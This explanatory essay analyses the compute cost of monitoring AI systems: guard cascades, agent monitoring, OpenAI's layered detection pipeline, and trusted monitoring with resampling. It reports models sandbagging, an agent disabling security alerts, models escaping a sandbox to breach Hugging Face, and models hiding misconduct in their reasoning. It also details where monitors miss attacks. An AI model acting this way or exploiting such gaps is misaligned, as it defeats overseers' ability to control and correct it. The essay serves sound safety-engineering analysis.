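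OpenAI reports GPT-5.4's monitorability at several lengths of reasoning, using a measure called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases the monitor leaves alone, though OpenAI uses a modified version for some of its tests. The measure is useful for tracking one model over time but a poor guide to spending. A monitor with 95% detection and 5% false positives scores 0.90, while one with 85% detection and 0.1% false positives scores 0.85, even though the first raises 50 times as many false alarms.

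Guan and colleagues also found that noise had distorted one of their results. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability seemed to drop late in training. By then the model was hardly sandbagging, and most of the supposed cases were ordinary wrong answers. They now use some of the samples to decide whether a test problem shows a real effect and the rest to score the monitor. Fewer than 10% of the problems then qualified late in training, too few to report. A test like the old one would be useless for comparing monitor budgets, because most of the cases it counts as sandbagging contain none for a monitor to detect, however long it thinks.

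### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford either a small monitor on all traffic or a large one on a random sample. If the monitors cost $c_S$ and $c_L$ per case and detect shares $D_S$ and $D_L$ at the same false positive rate, the budget $c_S$ lets the large monitor check a fraction $c_S/c_L$ of cases. Sampling therefore wins only if

$$\frac{D_L}{D_S} > \frac{c_L}{c_S}$$

With the same compute, a larger monitor catches more attacks than a smaller one only if its detection rate increases by a greater factor than its compute use. Real monitors seldom meet this condition. The larger Prompt Guard 2 takes 4.8 times as long as the smaller one but detects only 1.1 times as many attacks. In the accelerator time the smaller model takes to check every prompt, the larger could check 21% of them and would catch about 20% of the attacks instead of 89%. A monitor that uses eight times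 as much compute could check only 12.5% of prompts, so it can't catch more attacks than a smaller one that detects over 12.5%.

Sampling makes more sense when the same person attacks repeatedly and the developer can act on the account afterwards. A monitor with 90% detection that checks a random eighth of messages catches any one harmful message only 11% of the time, so it won't reliably stop a single dangerous answer. But it has a 91% chance of catching at least one of twenty harmful messages. A small monitor could miss all twenty if it consistently misclassifies that person's method.

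Combining a small monitor with a large one can do better than either alone. *SafeRoute* (2025) uses Llama Guard 3, whose 1-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 0.670 on a public test set and whose 8-billion version has 0.705. A hypothetical selector that calls the large guard only when the small one is wrong would rarely use the large guard and would score well above both, because the small guard is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. That score is an upper limit, since the selector requires the correct answers. The practical version is a trained router that predicts from the input where the small guard is likely to fail.

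Other systems use specialized guards instead of a larger general one. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a router that identifies the fields a prompt might threaten, such as cybersecurity, and calls only the guards trained for those fields. If it identifies none, it calls no specialized guards. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a filter that blocks prompts with high scores and admits those with low scores. For prompts in between, it lets the model answer and then checks the answer. The answer gives the second check better evidence than the prompt alone, but generating it uses the guarded model's compute, and the filter may then discard it.

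### Combining monitors by likelihood ratio

When two monitors disagree, the developer needs a rule for deciding which combinations of results to act on. The best rule comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. For each combination of results *x*, the developer calculates the likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{harmful})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The developer then flags combinations in descending order of ratio until the false positive rate reaches the allowed limit. No other rule using the same results detects more at that false positive rate.

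Consider a small monitor with 1% overhead that scores each case low, medium or high, and a large one with 8% overhead that either flags or clears it. Harmful cases get a high score 60% of the time, medium 30% and low 10%. For harmless cases the shares are 1%, 5% and 94%. The large monitor flags 90% of harmful cases and 2% of harmless ones. If the two make their mistakes independently, the six combinations look like this:

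| Small monitor | Large monitor | Share of harmful cases | Share of harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Flags | 54% | 0.02% | 2,700 |
| Medium | Flags | 27% | 0.10% | 270 |
| High | Clears | 6% | 0.98% | 6.1 |
| Low | Flags | 9% | 1.88% | 4.8 |
| Medium | Clears | 3% | 4.90% | 0.6 |
| Low | Clears | 1% | 92.12% | 0.01 |

With false positives capped at 0.12%, the developer flags the top two rows and detects 81% of harmful cases. Flagging whenever either monitor raises an alarm would detect 96% but also flag 3% of harmless cases, 25 times the limit.

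The table also shows that the large monitor is worth running only when the small monitor's score is medium or high. When the score is low, a flag from the large monitor produces a ratio of only 4.8, which is too low to act on under this cap, so running it can't change the decision. Medium and high scores make up 6% of harmless traffic, and running the large monitor only on those brings the total overhead to about 1.5%. Running both monitors on everything would raise the overhead to 9% and detect the same 81%.

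A tighter budget should go to the high scores first. Checking those adds 0.08% overhead and raises detection by 54 points, while checking the medium scores adds 0.4% and raises it by 27. Checking high scores therefore adds ten times as much detection per unit of compute, which matches the ratio between the likelihood ratios (60 for high scores and 6 for medium).

The multiplication is valid only if the monitors' errors are independent. Majhi and colleagues found that the SVM and Mamba shared just 23% of their errors on familiar attacks, which is encouraging for pairs built in very different ways. Two sizes of one guard, trained on the same examples, probably share more of their errors. A developer should measure how often each combination of the monitors' results occurs, using attacks like the ones the service will face, though attackers have a strong incentive to change those frequencies.

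### Whether small monitors are enough

The argument that small monitors are enough starts from the claim that most traffic is easy to judge, which seems right. GuardChain, a three-stage pipeline by Majhi and colleagues, settled 98% of familiar prompts with a list of fixed text patterns followed by LightGBM, leaving 2% for Mamba. More than half of the familiar prompts were attacks, while live traffic is mostly harmless.

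It also assumes that recognising harm takes less ability than causing it, especially when the guarded model writes down its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. The researchers asked a language model to rate whether a person could follow other models' written reasoning and reach the same answer from it, and several leading models scored well on hard benchmarks. But they measured how models reason by default, and they warn that their method is no substitute for testing models that try to evade a monitor. A 1-billion-parameter guard also may not be able to follow reasoning that a person can.

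A further premise is that larger monitors detect only a little more. The F1 comparisons support it, but they were measured at thresholds looser than most live services could use, and the Prompt Guard figures are evidence against it. I think a gap of only two points in F1 is weak evidence that a small guard is good enough.

The last step is that a larger monitor can correct the small one's mistakes. It can correct false positives but not misses, which never reach it. If the first stage passes on a share *p* of harmful cases and the second detects a share *d* of those, the cascade detects

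$$D = p \times d \le p$$

With *p* at 80%, even a perfect second stage leaves the system at 80%.

GuardChain ran into this limit on new attacks. Majhi and colleagues say the stages before Mamba confidently cleared 72% of them, but that figure (2,307 of 3,196) matches everything those stages missed, including 397 attacks that Mamba later caught. About 60% therefore got through the whole pipeline. Mamba alone caught 97.5%, so nearly all the attacks that got through must never have reached it. The pipeline cost about half as much as running Mamba on every prompt ($3.58 per million against $6.80), which is a poor trade if new attacks are the main worry. Even on familiar attacks, adding the fixed patterns in front of LightGBM lowered F1 from 0.968 to 0.909, because the patterns decided 18% of prompts before those prompts reached LightGBM.

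Escalating more cases from the first stage improves detection. When Majhi and colleagues tripled the width of the band of scores that GuardChain treats as uncertain, F1 on new attacks rose from 0.478 to 0.573, with almost no change on familiar ones. Running two very different low-compute monitors and escalating if either flags an input should help more, but would also cause more escalations. Neither method catches an attack that every first-stage monitor scores as clearly harmless.

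Developers can look for attacks that the first stage misses by sending a random sample of cleared traffic to the large monitor, but this is slow because harmful cases are so rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful and the first stage misses 20 of them, checking 1% of the cleared conversations has only about a one in five chance of finding a missed attack. Testers can find gaps much faster by planting known attacks in the traffic, but this only covers attacks they have already thought of.

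## Monitoring agents step by step and the 20% estimate

At each step of a task, an AI agent usually writes some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command, and reads the result. Checking this work generally takes more compute than screening a chat, because the record is long and a monitor can judge many actions only in light of earlier ones. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring of tool-using models adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

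### What an agent monitor has to read

A classifier can often recognise instructions for making a nerve agent from the text alone, because they are harmful whoever asked for them. But a command that deletes a folder could be what the user wanted or a serious breach. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications too. A monitor couldn't tell from the command alone whether anyone had authorised it. It would also need the agent's reasoning and the user's instruction, which might be tens of thousands of tokens back.

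Tool results make the record much longer. An agent can write a 30-token command and get back a 5,000-token file. A monitor can't safely skip these results, since they might contain an instruction planted by an attacker, or an error message showing that the agent was refused access before it found another way in. Developers can shorten long results before passing them to the monitor, but they may cut the evidence it needs.

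OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that could read an agent's written reasoning did substantially better, in almost every setting, than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that thought for longer also tended to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can match a larger one that thinks briefly, and is easier to monitor, but it uses more inference compute. The researchers call this extra compute a monitorability tax.

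Most of the extra compute comes from the guarded model, so the overhead percentage leaves most of it out. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and a 50-billion-parameter model needs 3,000. Switching to the smaller model would raise the guarded model's compute from 200 trillion operations to 300 trillion. An 8-billion-parameter monitor would have three times as much to read, so its compute would rise from 16 trillion operations to 48 trillion. The reported overhead would double from 8% to 16%, while the total compute for the task would rise by 61%.

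### Rereading the history

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, including its reasoning, commands and tool results. The guarded model caches what it has already processed, so it handles 50,000 tokens in all. A monitor that rereads the whole history after every step handles far more:

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 1{,}000 \times \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 1{,}275{,}000$$

This is 25.5 times as many tokens as the monitor would process if it read each token once. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. At 100 steps, the monitor would process 5.05 million tokens.

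The simplest remedy is to check less often. If a monitor makes *k* evenly spaced checks and rereads everything each time, it processes (*k* + 1)/2 times as many tokens as a single reading would take. The table gives the overhead of an 8-billion-parameter monitor beside a 100-billion-parameter agent, leaving out the monitor's instructions and verdicts:

| Schedule for a 50-step task | Tokens the monitor processes | Overhead |
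|---|---|---|
| Every step, rereading everything | 1,275,000 | 204% |
| Every 5 steps, rereading everything | 275,000 | 44% |
| Every step, reading only the latest 5 steps | 240,000 | 38% |
| Every 10 steps, rereading everything | 150,000 | 24% |
| Every step, with a cache | 50,000 | 8% |
| Once, at the end | 50,000 | 8% |

Periodic checks save compute but delay detection. If the monitor runs every ten steps, the agent can take nine more steps after a harmful one before the monitor reads any of them. Reading only the latest steps keeps the delay short, but the monitor won't have the user's original instruction unless the developer includes it in every check.

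A cache lets the monitor check every step and still process each token of the history only once. It works best when the developer puts the history first and the question for the monitor last, because new steps then extend the cached text without changing it. The monitor still has to process the question and write a verdict at each check. If the question and verdict total 300 tokens, 50 checks add 15,000 tokens, and the overhead rises from 8% to 10.4%.

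By the rule given earlier, attention over this history raises the single-reading overhead from 8% to about 10% if the agent's model is 10,000 wide and the monitor is 4,000 wide.

Keeping a cache also takes memory. Based on How To Scale Your Model's figures for Llama 2 13B, a 50,000-token cache would take up between 8 and 41 gigabytes, depending on the design. If an agent spends minutes waiting for a test to finish, a busy server may discard the monitor's cache to make room for other work. Each time, the monitor has to reread the history so far, which averages about 25,000 tokens. Losing the cache five times during the task would raise the overhead from 8% to about 28%.

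Developers who pay by the token save less from caching, because providers usually charge something for cached text. If that charge is a tenth of the normal rate, a monitor making 50 checks would use 1,225,000 cached tokens and 50,000 new ones, which would cost as much as 172,500 new tokens. This is about 3.5 times the price of a single reading, even though the number of operations hardly changes.

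### OpenAI's first monitor for internal coding agents

OpenAI avoided the rereading problem in March 2026 by reviewing each session after it ended. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's strongest models. The system checked coding agents' internal reasoning and the tools they had used for conduct at odds with the user's intent or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

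A monitor this capable may be about as large as the agent it checks. In the 50-step example, a monitor of equal size that reads the session and a 200-token question once, then writes a 300-token verdict, adds 101% to the operations. It could add much less accelerator time, because it mostly reads, while the agent generates a lot of text. In Epoch AI's example of a fully used rack, a generated token takes 12 times as long as one the model reads. At that ratio, if the agent generates 300 of the 1,000 tokens in each step, the monitor adds about 25% to accelerator time.

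Reviewing finished sessions can't stop an agent partway through. That matters more for long tasks, when an agent may work for hours before handing back control. The case for live monitoring became much stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code.

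### The August estimate and what it covers

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI puts the monitoring overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and says this varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads.

The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. After deciding on 7 August that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Earlier monitoring focused on internal deployments of frontier models and the largest reinforcement learning runs.

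The system starts with activation probes, which score every token the model generates. The probes pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more compute. The investigators look at the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning.

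The 20% is a share of inference, which is only part of a training run. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, because the token is run through the model again and the weights are then adjusted by working backwards through the layers. If OpenAI trained once on every token, inference would make up a quarter of the run's operations, and monitoring at 20% of inference would add 5% to the total. Inference would take up a larger share of accelerator time, because generation is slow. If it took two-thirds of the run's time, and the 20% refers to time, monitoring would add 13%.

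OpenAI's total spending on monitoring depends on how much of its inference the system covers. If it covered a quarter, monitoring would add 5% to OpenAI's total inference compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the share covered. A spokesperson said the 20% figure reflects internal research and that the company wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

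The August post doesn't say how much of the 20% each stage uses, or how much the figure varies between workloads. The 20% is an estimate for one company's mix of work at one time, and a developer with longer tasks or a larger monitor could easily see a different figure.

### The four layers of October

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which divides the system into four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. Each layer uses more compute per case than the one before.

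Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI set to catch as many problems as possible, even if that meant many false alarms. According to Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology outlet, the company is still evaluating whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

Layer 1 is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. NDTV Profit reports that frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to this reviewer. For those workloads, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free context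 space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

A check at each summary lets the reviewer see the full text before the summary replaces it. Summaries also limit rereading, because the agent's context can't grow beyond a fixed size. On a six-hour task, twelve half-hourly checks that reread everything would process 6.5 times as many tokens as a single reading. If the agent summarised every hour and the summaries were short, each check would cover at most an hour of text, and the total would fall to about 1.5 times a single reading.

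If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent in Layer 2 reconstructs what happened. It can read the monitored agent's whole history, including text from before the summaries, and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that may need intervention, such as an escape from a sandbox, while the alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying even when it poses no immediate danger.

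Layer 3 applies to sensitive workloads, including internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning. It compares the agent's record with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, system measurements and past incidents, before deciding whether to alert a person. An agent's account of its actions can be incomplete or wrong, and a network log gives a separate record of which machines the agent contacted. For workloads without this layer, the Layer 2 security investigator can alert people directly.

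### How the system changed between March and October

The biggest difference from the August account is that by October two of the most sensitive workloads had no probe stage, whereas in August all the monitoring started with probes. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. If that means they flag a large share of this traffic, a probe stage would save little compute, because the reviewer would have to read most of the traffic anyway.

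| Account | Workloads | First check |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Internal coding agents | A reviewer reads each finished session |
| August 2026 | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at Sol's level or above; all use of Astra with tools | Probes score every generated token |
| October 2026 | All reinforcement learning, evaluations and tool use for models at Astra's level or above; most workloads of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking; all internal Codex traffic | Probes, except that frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic start with the reviewer |

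Alerts also became faster, with high-priority ones now typically reaching staff within 15 minutes, and some can pause the affected work automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines for reinforcement learning had already recommended live monitoring with a high detection rate and automatic pauses. Diario TI also describes a version of the monitoring for customers' tool use on models above OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking ability.

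These changes make it risky to apply the August estimate to the October system. Sending all of a workload to the reviewer raises that workload's overhead, while a smaller reviewer or better caching would lower it. Wider coverage has no predictable effect on the percentage, because it adds to both the monitoring compute and the compute being monitored.

The layers run asynchronously, so training continues without waiting for investigations to finish. When a training example triggers a monitor, OpenAI keeps the example in the run and leaves its reward unchanged. Lowering the reward could teach the model to hide misconduct in its reasoning, which OpenAI has seen happen. Asynchronous checks can also run in large batches or wait briefly for idle accelerators, so they take less accelerator time than checks that hold up every step.

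OpenAI tested the new monitors on recordings of the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. This is good evidence that the system can catch an attack of that kind, but OpenAI had strengthened the monitors with that incident in mind. A live case in September is more convincing. During a training run, a model reached the internet through the system that looks up website addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

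OpenAI also compared reviewer models and found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more than those built on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. The company attributes part of the advantage to its monitoring prompt, which it had optimised for Sol. METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety organisations, have reviewed the system as it stood in July, before the expansion.

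### An illustrative budget that reaches 20%

The following budget shows how a layered system could reach 20% overhead. The numbers are invented for illustration and aren't OpenAI's. The agent again takes 50 steps of 1,000 tokens, and every monitor after the probes is as large as the guarded model.

Suppose the probes flag 10% of sessions. A random 5% of the remaining 90% adds another 4.5%, so the reviewer sees 14.5%. In general, if the probes flag a share *r*, the reviewer sees

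$$r + 0.05\,(1 - r) = 0.05 + 0.95\,r$$

The reviewer checks each of these sessions five times with a cache, and each check adds 500 tokens for the instructions and verdict. It therefore processes 52,500 tokens per session, or 1.05 times as many as the agent. The investigating agent examines 1% of sessions and processes four times as many tokens as the original agent, because it reads the history and then takes many steps of its own. The comparison with outside logs covers 0.1% of sessions and takes eight times as many tokens.

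| Layer | Share of sessions | Compute per session, relative to the agent's | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 100% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Reviewer | 14.5% | 1.05 | 15.2% |
| Investigating agent | 1% | 4 | 4.0% |
| Cross-check against logs | 0.1% | 8 | 0.8% |
| Total | | | 20.1% |

The reviewer accounts for three-quarters of the total, so the total depends mostly on how much the reviewer reads. It would rise to 30% if the probes flagged 20% of sessions instead of 10%, and fall to 12% if they flagged only 2%. Without a cache, the reviewer would reread the history at each of its five checks, and the total would reach 49%.

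The random sample uses 4.7 points, almost a quarter of the budget. Better probes can't reduce this, since the reviewer sees at least 5% of sessions even if the probes flag none. A type of misbehaviour that the probes always miss would have to occur in 14 sessions to have an even chance of appearing in the sample, and in 45 for a 90% chance.

In a workload without probes, the reviewer reads every session, which raises the overhead in this budget to 110%. A reviewer about a seventh the size of the guarded model would bring the overhead back to roughly 20%. Such differences between workloads could explain much of the variation that OpenAI mentions.

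A much simpler system could have a similar overhead. The March-style monitor in the earlier example reads each finished session only once and has an overhead of 25% in accelerator time. The 20% figure alone is therefore weak evidence of how often OpenAI's reviewer runs or how large it is.

### Why 20% and 1% measure different jobs

Anthropic's 1% is the overhead of screening conversations for dangerous content, mainly to stop users from getting help with weapons. The user is usually the attacker, and the monitor has to decide quickly whether to cut off a reply. OpenAI's 20% is the overhead of checking whether a model using tools has exceeded its permissions, deceived someone or escaped its environment. Here the model itself may be the source of the harm. OpenAI also tracks the monitor's flags over a training run to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause it.

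The fiftyfold saving from Google's cascade also comes from content screening, so neither company's figure is much help in estimating the compute needed to monitor an agent through a long task.

The illustrative budget roughly shows where the gap could come from. Anthropic's second-stage classifier checks 5.5% of traffic, so if its overhead is 1%, it would add about 18% if it checked everything. The reviewer in the budget is as large as the guarded model, which raises the overhead 5.5-fold. It also checks 14.5% of sessions instead of 5.5%, which raises the overhead another 2.6-fold, and its repeated checks raise it by a further 5%. Together these turn 1% into 15%, and the two later layers add most of the remaining five points.

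Content screening can use more compute than this, as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner does. A developer could keep the compute for agent monitoring low by using small monitors, rare checks or a narrow first stage, but the monitoring would detect less.

The two percentages also apply to different amounts of compute. Anthropic's system screens all the traffic to a model, whereas OpenAI's estimate covers only the inference that OpenAI chose to monitor. If tool-using training and evaluations made up 5% of a developer's inference compute, monitoring them at 20% would use as much compute as screening everything at 1%. The overheads add, so a workload that receives both protections would have an overhead of about 21%.

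## Counting the extra calls in trusted monitoring and resampling

OpenAI's 20% estimate covers the compute for reading what an agent has done. A developer who doubts the guarded model can also have it attempt the same step several times and compare the attempts. In the worked example below, monitoring every step and repeating one step in ten adds 38% to the guarded model's compute, while repeating every step adds 290%.

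### Two ways to check a model that may not be reliable

A trusted monitor is a model that the developer considers safe enough to rely on for checking another, usually stronger, model. It reads each step the other model takes and scores how suspicious the step looks.

Resampling means drawing more answers from the guarded model at the same step, with the same context. For an agent, each sample is a proposed action, and the system runs none until it has chosen one.

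The extra samples show whether the first one was typical. If the guarded model takes a certain action half the time at that step, four extra samples will all miss that action only 6% of the time (0.5⁴). An action that none of them repeats is therefore probably unusual for the model.

The extra samples also provide alternatives to the original action. If half of the model's samples are acceptable, four more will include at least one acceptable action 94% of the time. If only a tenth are acceptable, the chance is 34%. These figures assume independent samples, and resampling doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

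Best-of-*n* sampling makes the same calls but uses them to score *n* answers and keep the best one. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model answer problems from a 2025 mathematics contest. Single answers were right 51.9% of the time. With 32 answers per problem, keeping the one that a small scoring model rated highest raised accuracy to 60.8%, and taking the most common answer raised it to 66.6%. A developer who resamples for safety keeps the least suspicious action, which may not be the most useful one, so the same compute may bring little or no improvement in quality.

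The purpose also affects how many samples are worth drawing. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) finds that extra samples keep helping when a verifier can pick out one correct answer among them, but otherwise stop helping once the most common answer is settled. Looking for an acceptable action is like the case with a verifier, provided the monitor can recognise such an action. If it can't, extra samples give it more chances to choose badly. In Montgomery and colleagues' tests, the scoring model's choices stopped improving, and sometimes got worse, as the number of answers grew.

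### The overhead formula

Let the guarded model's ordinary compute for one step be 1. The monitor checks every step at a cost of *m*. On a share *p* of steps, the system draws *k* extra samples. Each one costs *s* to generate, after reusing the cached context, and *m* to check. The overhead per step is

$$\text{overhead} = m + p\,k\,(s + m)$$

With *m* = 0.1, *k* = 4 and *s* = 0.6, each extra sample adds 0.7 to a step's compute, so resampling a step adds 2.8. If the system resamples 10% of steps, the overhead is 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.38.

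| Share of steps resampled | Overhead |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 150% |
| Every step | 290% |

Above a share of 3.6%, resampling uses more compute than the monitor's first checks. If the monitor also caches the context, it has to read only the new sample, so the formula's total is slightly too high. If the compute for each repeat check is 0.02 instead of 0.1, the 38% falls to 35%.

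### What an extra sample costs

Caching works well for an extra sample because its context is identical to the first sample's. The saving depends on whether the developer measures it in operations, time or money.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 350,000 steps by coding agents. The median step reads about 119,000 cached tokens, adds 875 new ones and writes 214. An extra sample of a step with those counts has to generate only the 214 tokens again, so *s* is 214/1,089, or about 0.2, in operations. If generating a token takes 12 times as long as reading one, as in Epoch AI's example of a fully used rack, *s* is about 0.75 in accelerator time.

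At the Claude Opus prices that Zhu and colleagues list, *s* is 0.93. The provider charges a tenth of the normal input rate for cached tokens, but there are so many that they account for 59.5% of spending over all the recorded steps. New input accounts for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. These shares give an *s* of about 0.73.

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) compared research agents with and without caching and found that caching reduced the price of their sessions by 41% to 80%.

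Losing the cache during a long wait makes extra samples more expensive. *TokTier* (2026) calculates from Zhu and colleagues' data that the cached share of a step's input averages 96% after a pause of less than a minute, but 17% after more than an hour. If a step with the median token counts waited that long for a reviewer, the first extra sample would cost about nine times as much as the original step at the Opus rates, though later samples could use the refilled cache. Most of this cost comes from the wait, because the agent would have to reload its context to continue even without resampling.

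### What a check costs

The monitor's relative compute, *m*, varies even more. Montgomery and colleagues' scoring model has 1.5 billion parameters and gives a score without generating text. It uses 2.0% as many operations as generating the answers it checks, and takes 0.1% as long. A verifier that is as large as the guarded model and writes out its reasoning uses about 155% as many operations as generating the answers.

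A monitor can also be larger than the model it checks. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) calls small verifiers the natural choice in practice, but one of its tests pairs a 3-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter verifier. If both process the same text once, *m* is 2.3.

For agents, *m* depends heavily on whether the monitor has a cache. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) reports 52 to 357 tokens of context for every token the agents write. On a step with Zhu and colleagues' median token counts, a monitor without a cache would process 110 times as many tokens as one with a cache. Without a cache, a monitor a hundredth of the guarded model's size would have an *m* of about 1.1 instead of 0.01, before counting attention.

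### Which variable matters most

The next table changes one variable at a time and keeps the others at the example's values, with 10% of steps resampled:

| Variable | Range | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps resampled, *p* | 1% to 100% | 13% to 290% |
| Cost of a check, *m* | 0.02 to 1.55 | 27% to 241% |
| Extra samples, *k* | 1 to 8 | 17% to 66% |
| Cost of an extra sample, *s* | 0.2 to 0.93 | 22% to 51% |

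The share of steps resampled changes the overhead most across its range. The compute per check has nearly as large an effect, but only because its range includes a monitor that writes long reasoning. For small changes, *p* and *k* matter equally. Halving either one reduces the overhead from 38% to 24%, while halving *m* reduces it to 31%.

Each extra sample adds the same amount of compute but helps less than the one before. If half of the guarded model's samples are acceptable, going from four extra samples to eight raises the chance of finding an acceptable one from 94% to 99.6% and the overhead from 38% to 66%.

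### Selective and universal resampling

Universal resampling repeats every step, while selective resampling repeats only the steps that a first check selects. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) tested universal resampling as a way to improve performance. Their agent proposed five actions at every step and took the most common one. On one set of web tasks, this raised token use from 96,000 to 460,000 per task and success from 38.8% to 42.4%. On another set with longer tasks, success fell from 22.6% to 20.2%, and to 15.1% when the agent proposed twenty actions per step. Lee and colleagues think the votes were split between actions that meant the same thing but were worded differently.

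They then added an arbiter, another call to the same model to choose among the five proposals. Calling it only when the proposals disagreed enough, on roughly 40% to 60% of steps, gave 47.9% success on the first set at the best setting, compared with 42.8% when the arbiter ran on every step. But it reduced token use by only 8%, because the agent still generated five proposals at every step, so *p* in the formula was still 100%. To reduce the overhead from 290% to 38%, the system has to decide which steps to resample before it draws the extra samples, which it can do using the monitor's first score.

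The monitor keeps *p* low only if most of its scores are clearly high or clearly low. If it gave every step the same middling score, *p* would rise to 100%. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade of a low-compute verifier and a high-compute one. On small Sudoku puzzles, the cascade solved 43.1% with 2.87 high-compute checks per puzzle, compared with 44.2% and 5.32 checks when every move got one, a 46% reduction in checks. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the low-compute verifier's scores were less decisive, the reduction was about 29% and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 60%.

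If the monitor flags 10% of steps and the system also resamples a random 5% of the rest, as OpenAI's agent monitoring does with unflagged traffic, the overhead rises from 38% to 51%.

### Delay when the calls run in sequence

In Zhu and colleagues' data, the model takes an average of 11.5 seconds to generate a step. Suppose a check takes one second and each extra sample takes as long as the first. If the calls run one after another, the first check and four extra samples with their checks add 51 seconds to a resampled step. If the extra samples and their checks run in parallel, the added time falls to 13.5 seconds.

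Resampling 10% of steps adds an average delay of 6 seconds per step if the samples are generated in sequence and 2.3 seconds if they are generated in parallel. A typical request in the data takes 8.8 steps and 4.3 minutes, so resampling would add about 53 seconds in sequence or 20 seconds in parallel.

Generating a few answers together can take little extra time if the chip has spare capacity. On one Nvidia H100, Montgomery and colleagues generated one answer in 273 seconds, four in 288 seconds, and eight in 448 seconds.

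A system that draws samples in sequence can stop at the first acceptable one. If half of the samples are acceptable, it needs an average of 1.9 extra samples instead of four, which reduces the overhead from 38% to 23%. A resampled step then takes about 24 seconds longer, which is still a longer delay than with parallel sampling.

Universal resampling can have the shortest delay of all, even though it uses a lot of compute. Because it always takes five samples, the system can start them together. The user waits for the slowest sample and the checks, which can also run in parallel.

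### When the guarded model pulls ahead

If a trusted monitor stays the same size, it adds relatively less compute as the guarded model grows. If the guarded model goes from 100 billion to 400 billion parameters, *m* falls from 0.1 to 0.025 and the example's overhead falls from 38% to 27.5%. The overhead can't fall below 24%, because the extra samples come from the guarded model and their compute grows in proportion to that of an ordinary step.

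Price changes can move the ratio in the other direction. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for the less capable Fable 5.1. Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 in Zhu and colleagues' list, so a Haiku monitor's input price is an eighth of the guarded model's with Fable 5.2, up from a tenth with Fable 5.1.

Cached tokens can raise the ratio further. They cost $0.20 per million with Fable 5.2 and $0.10 with Haiku 4.5. On a step with the median token counts, Haiku's *m* would be about a third, even though its other prices are an eighth of Fable's. OpenAI charges five times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Sol in every category, including cached tokens. Sol's *m* as a monitor for Astra would be about 0.19.

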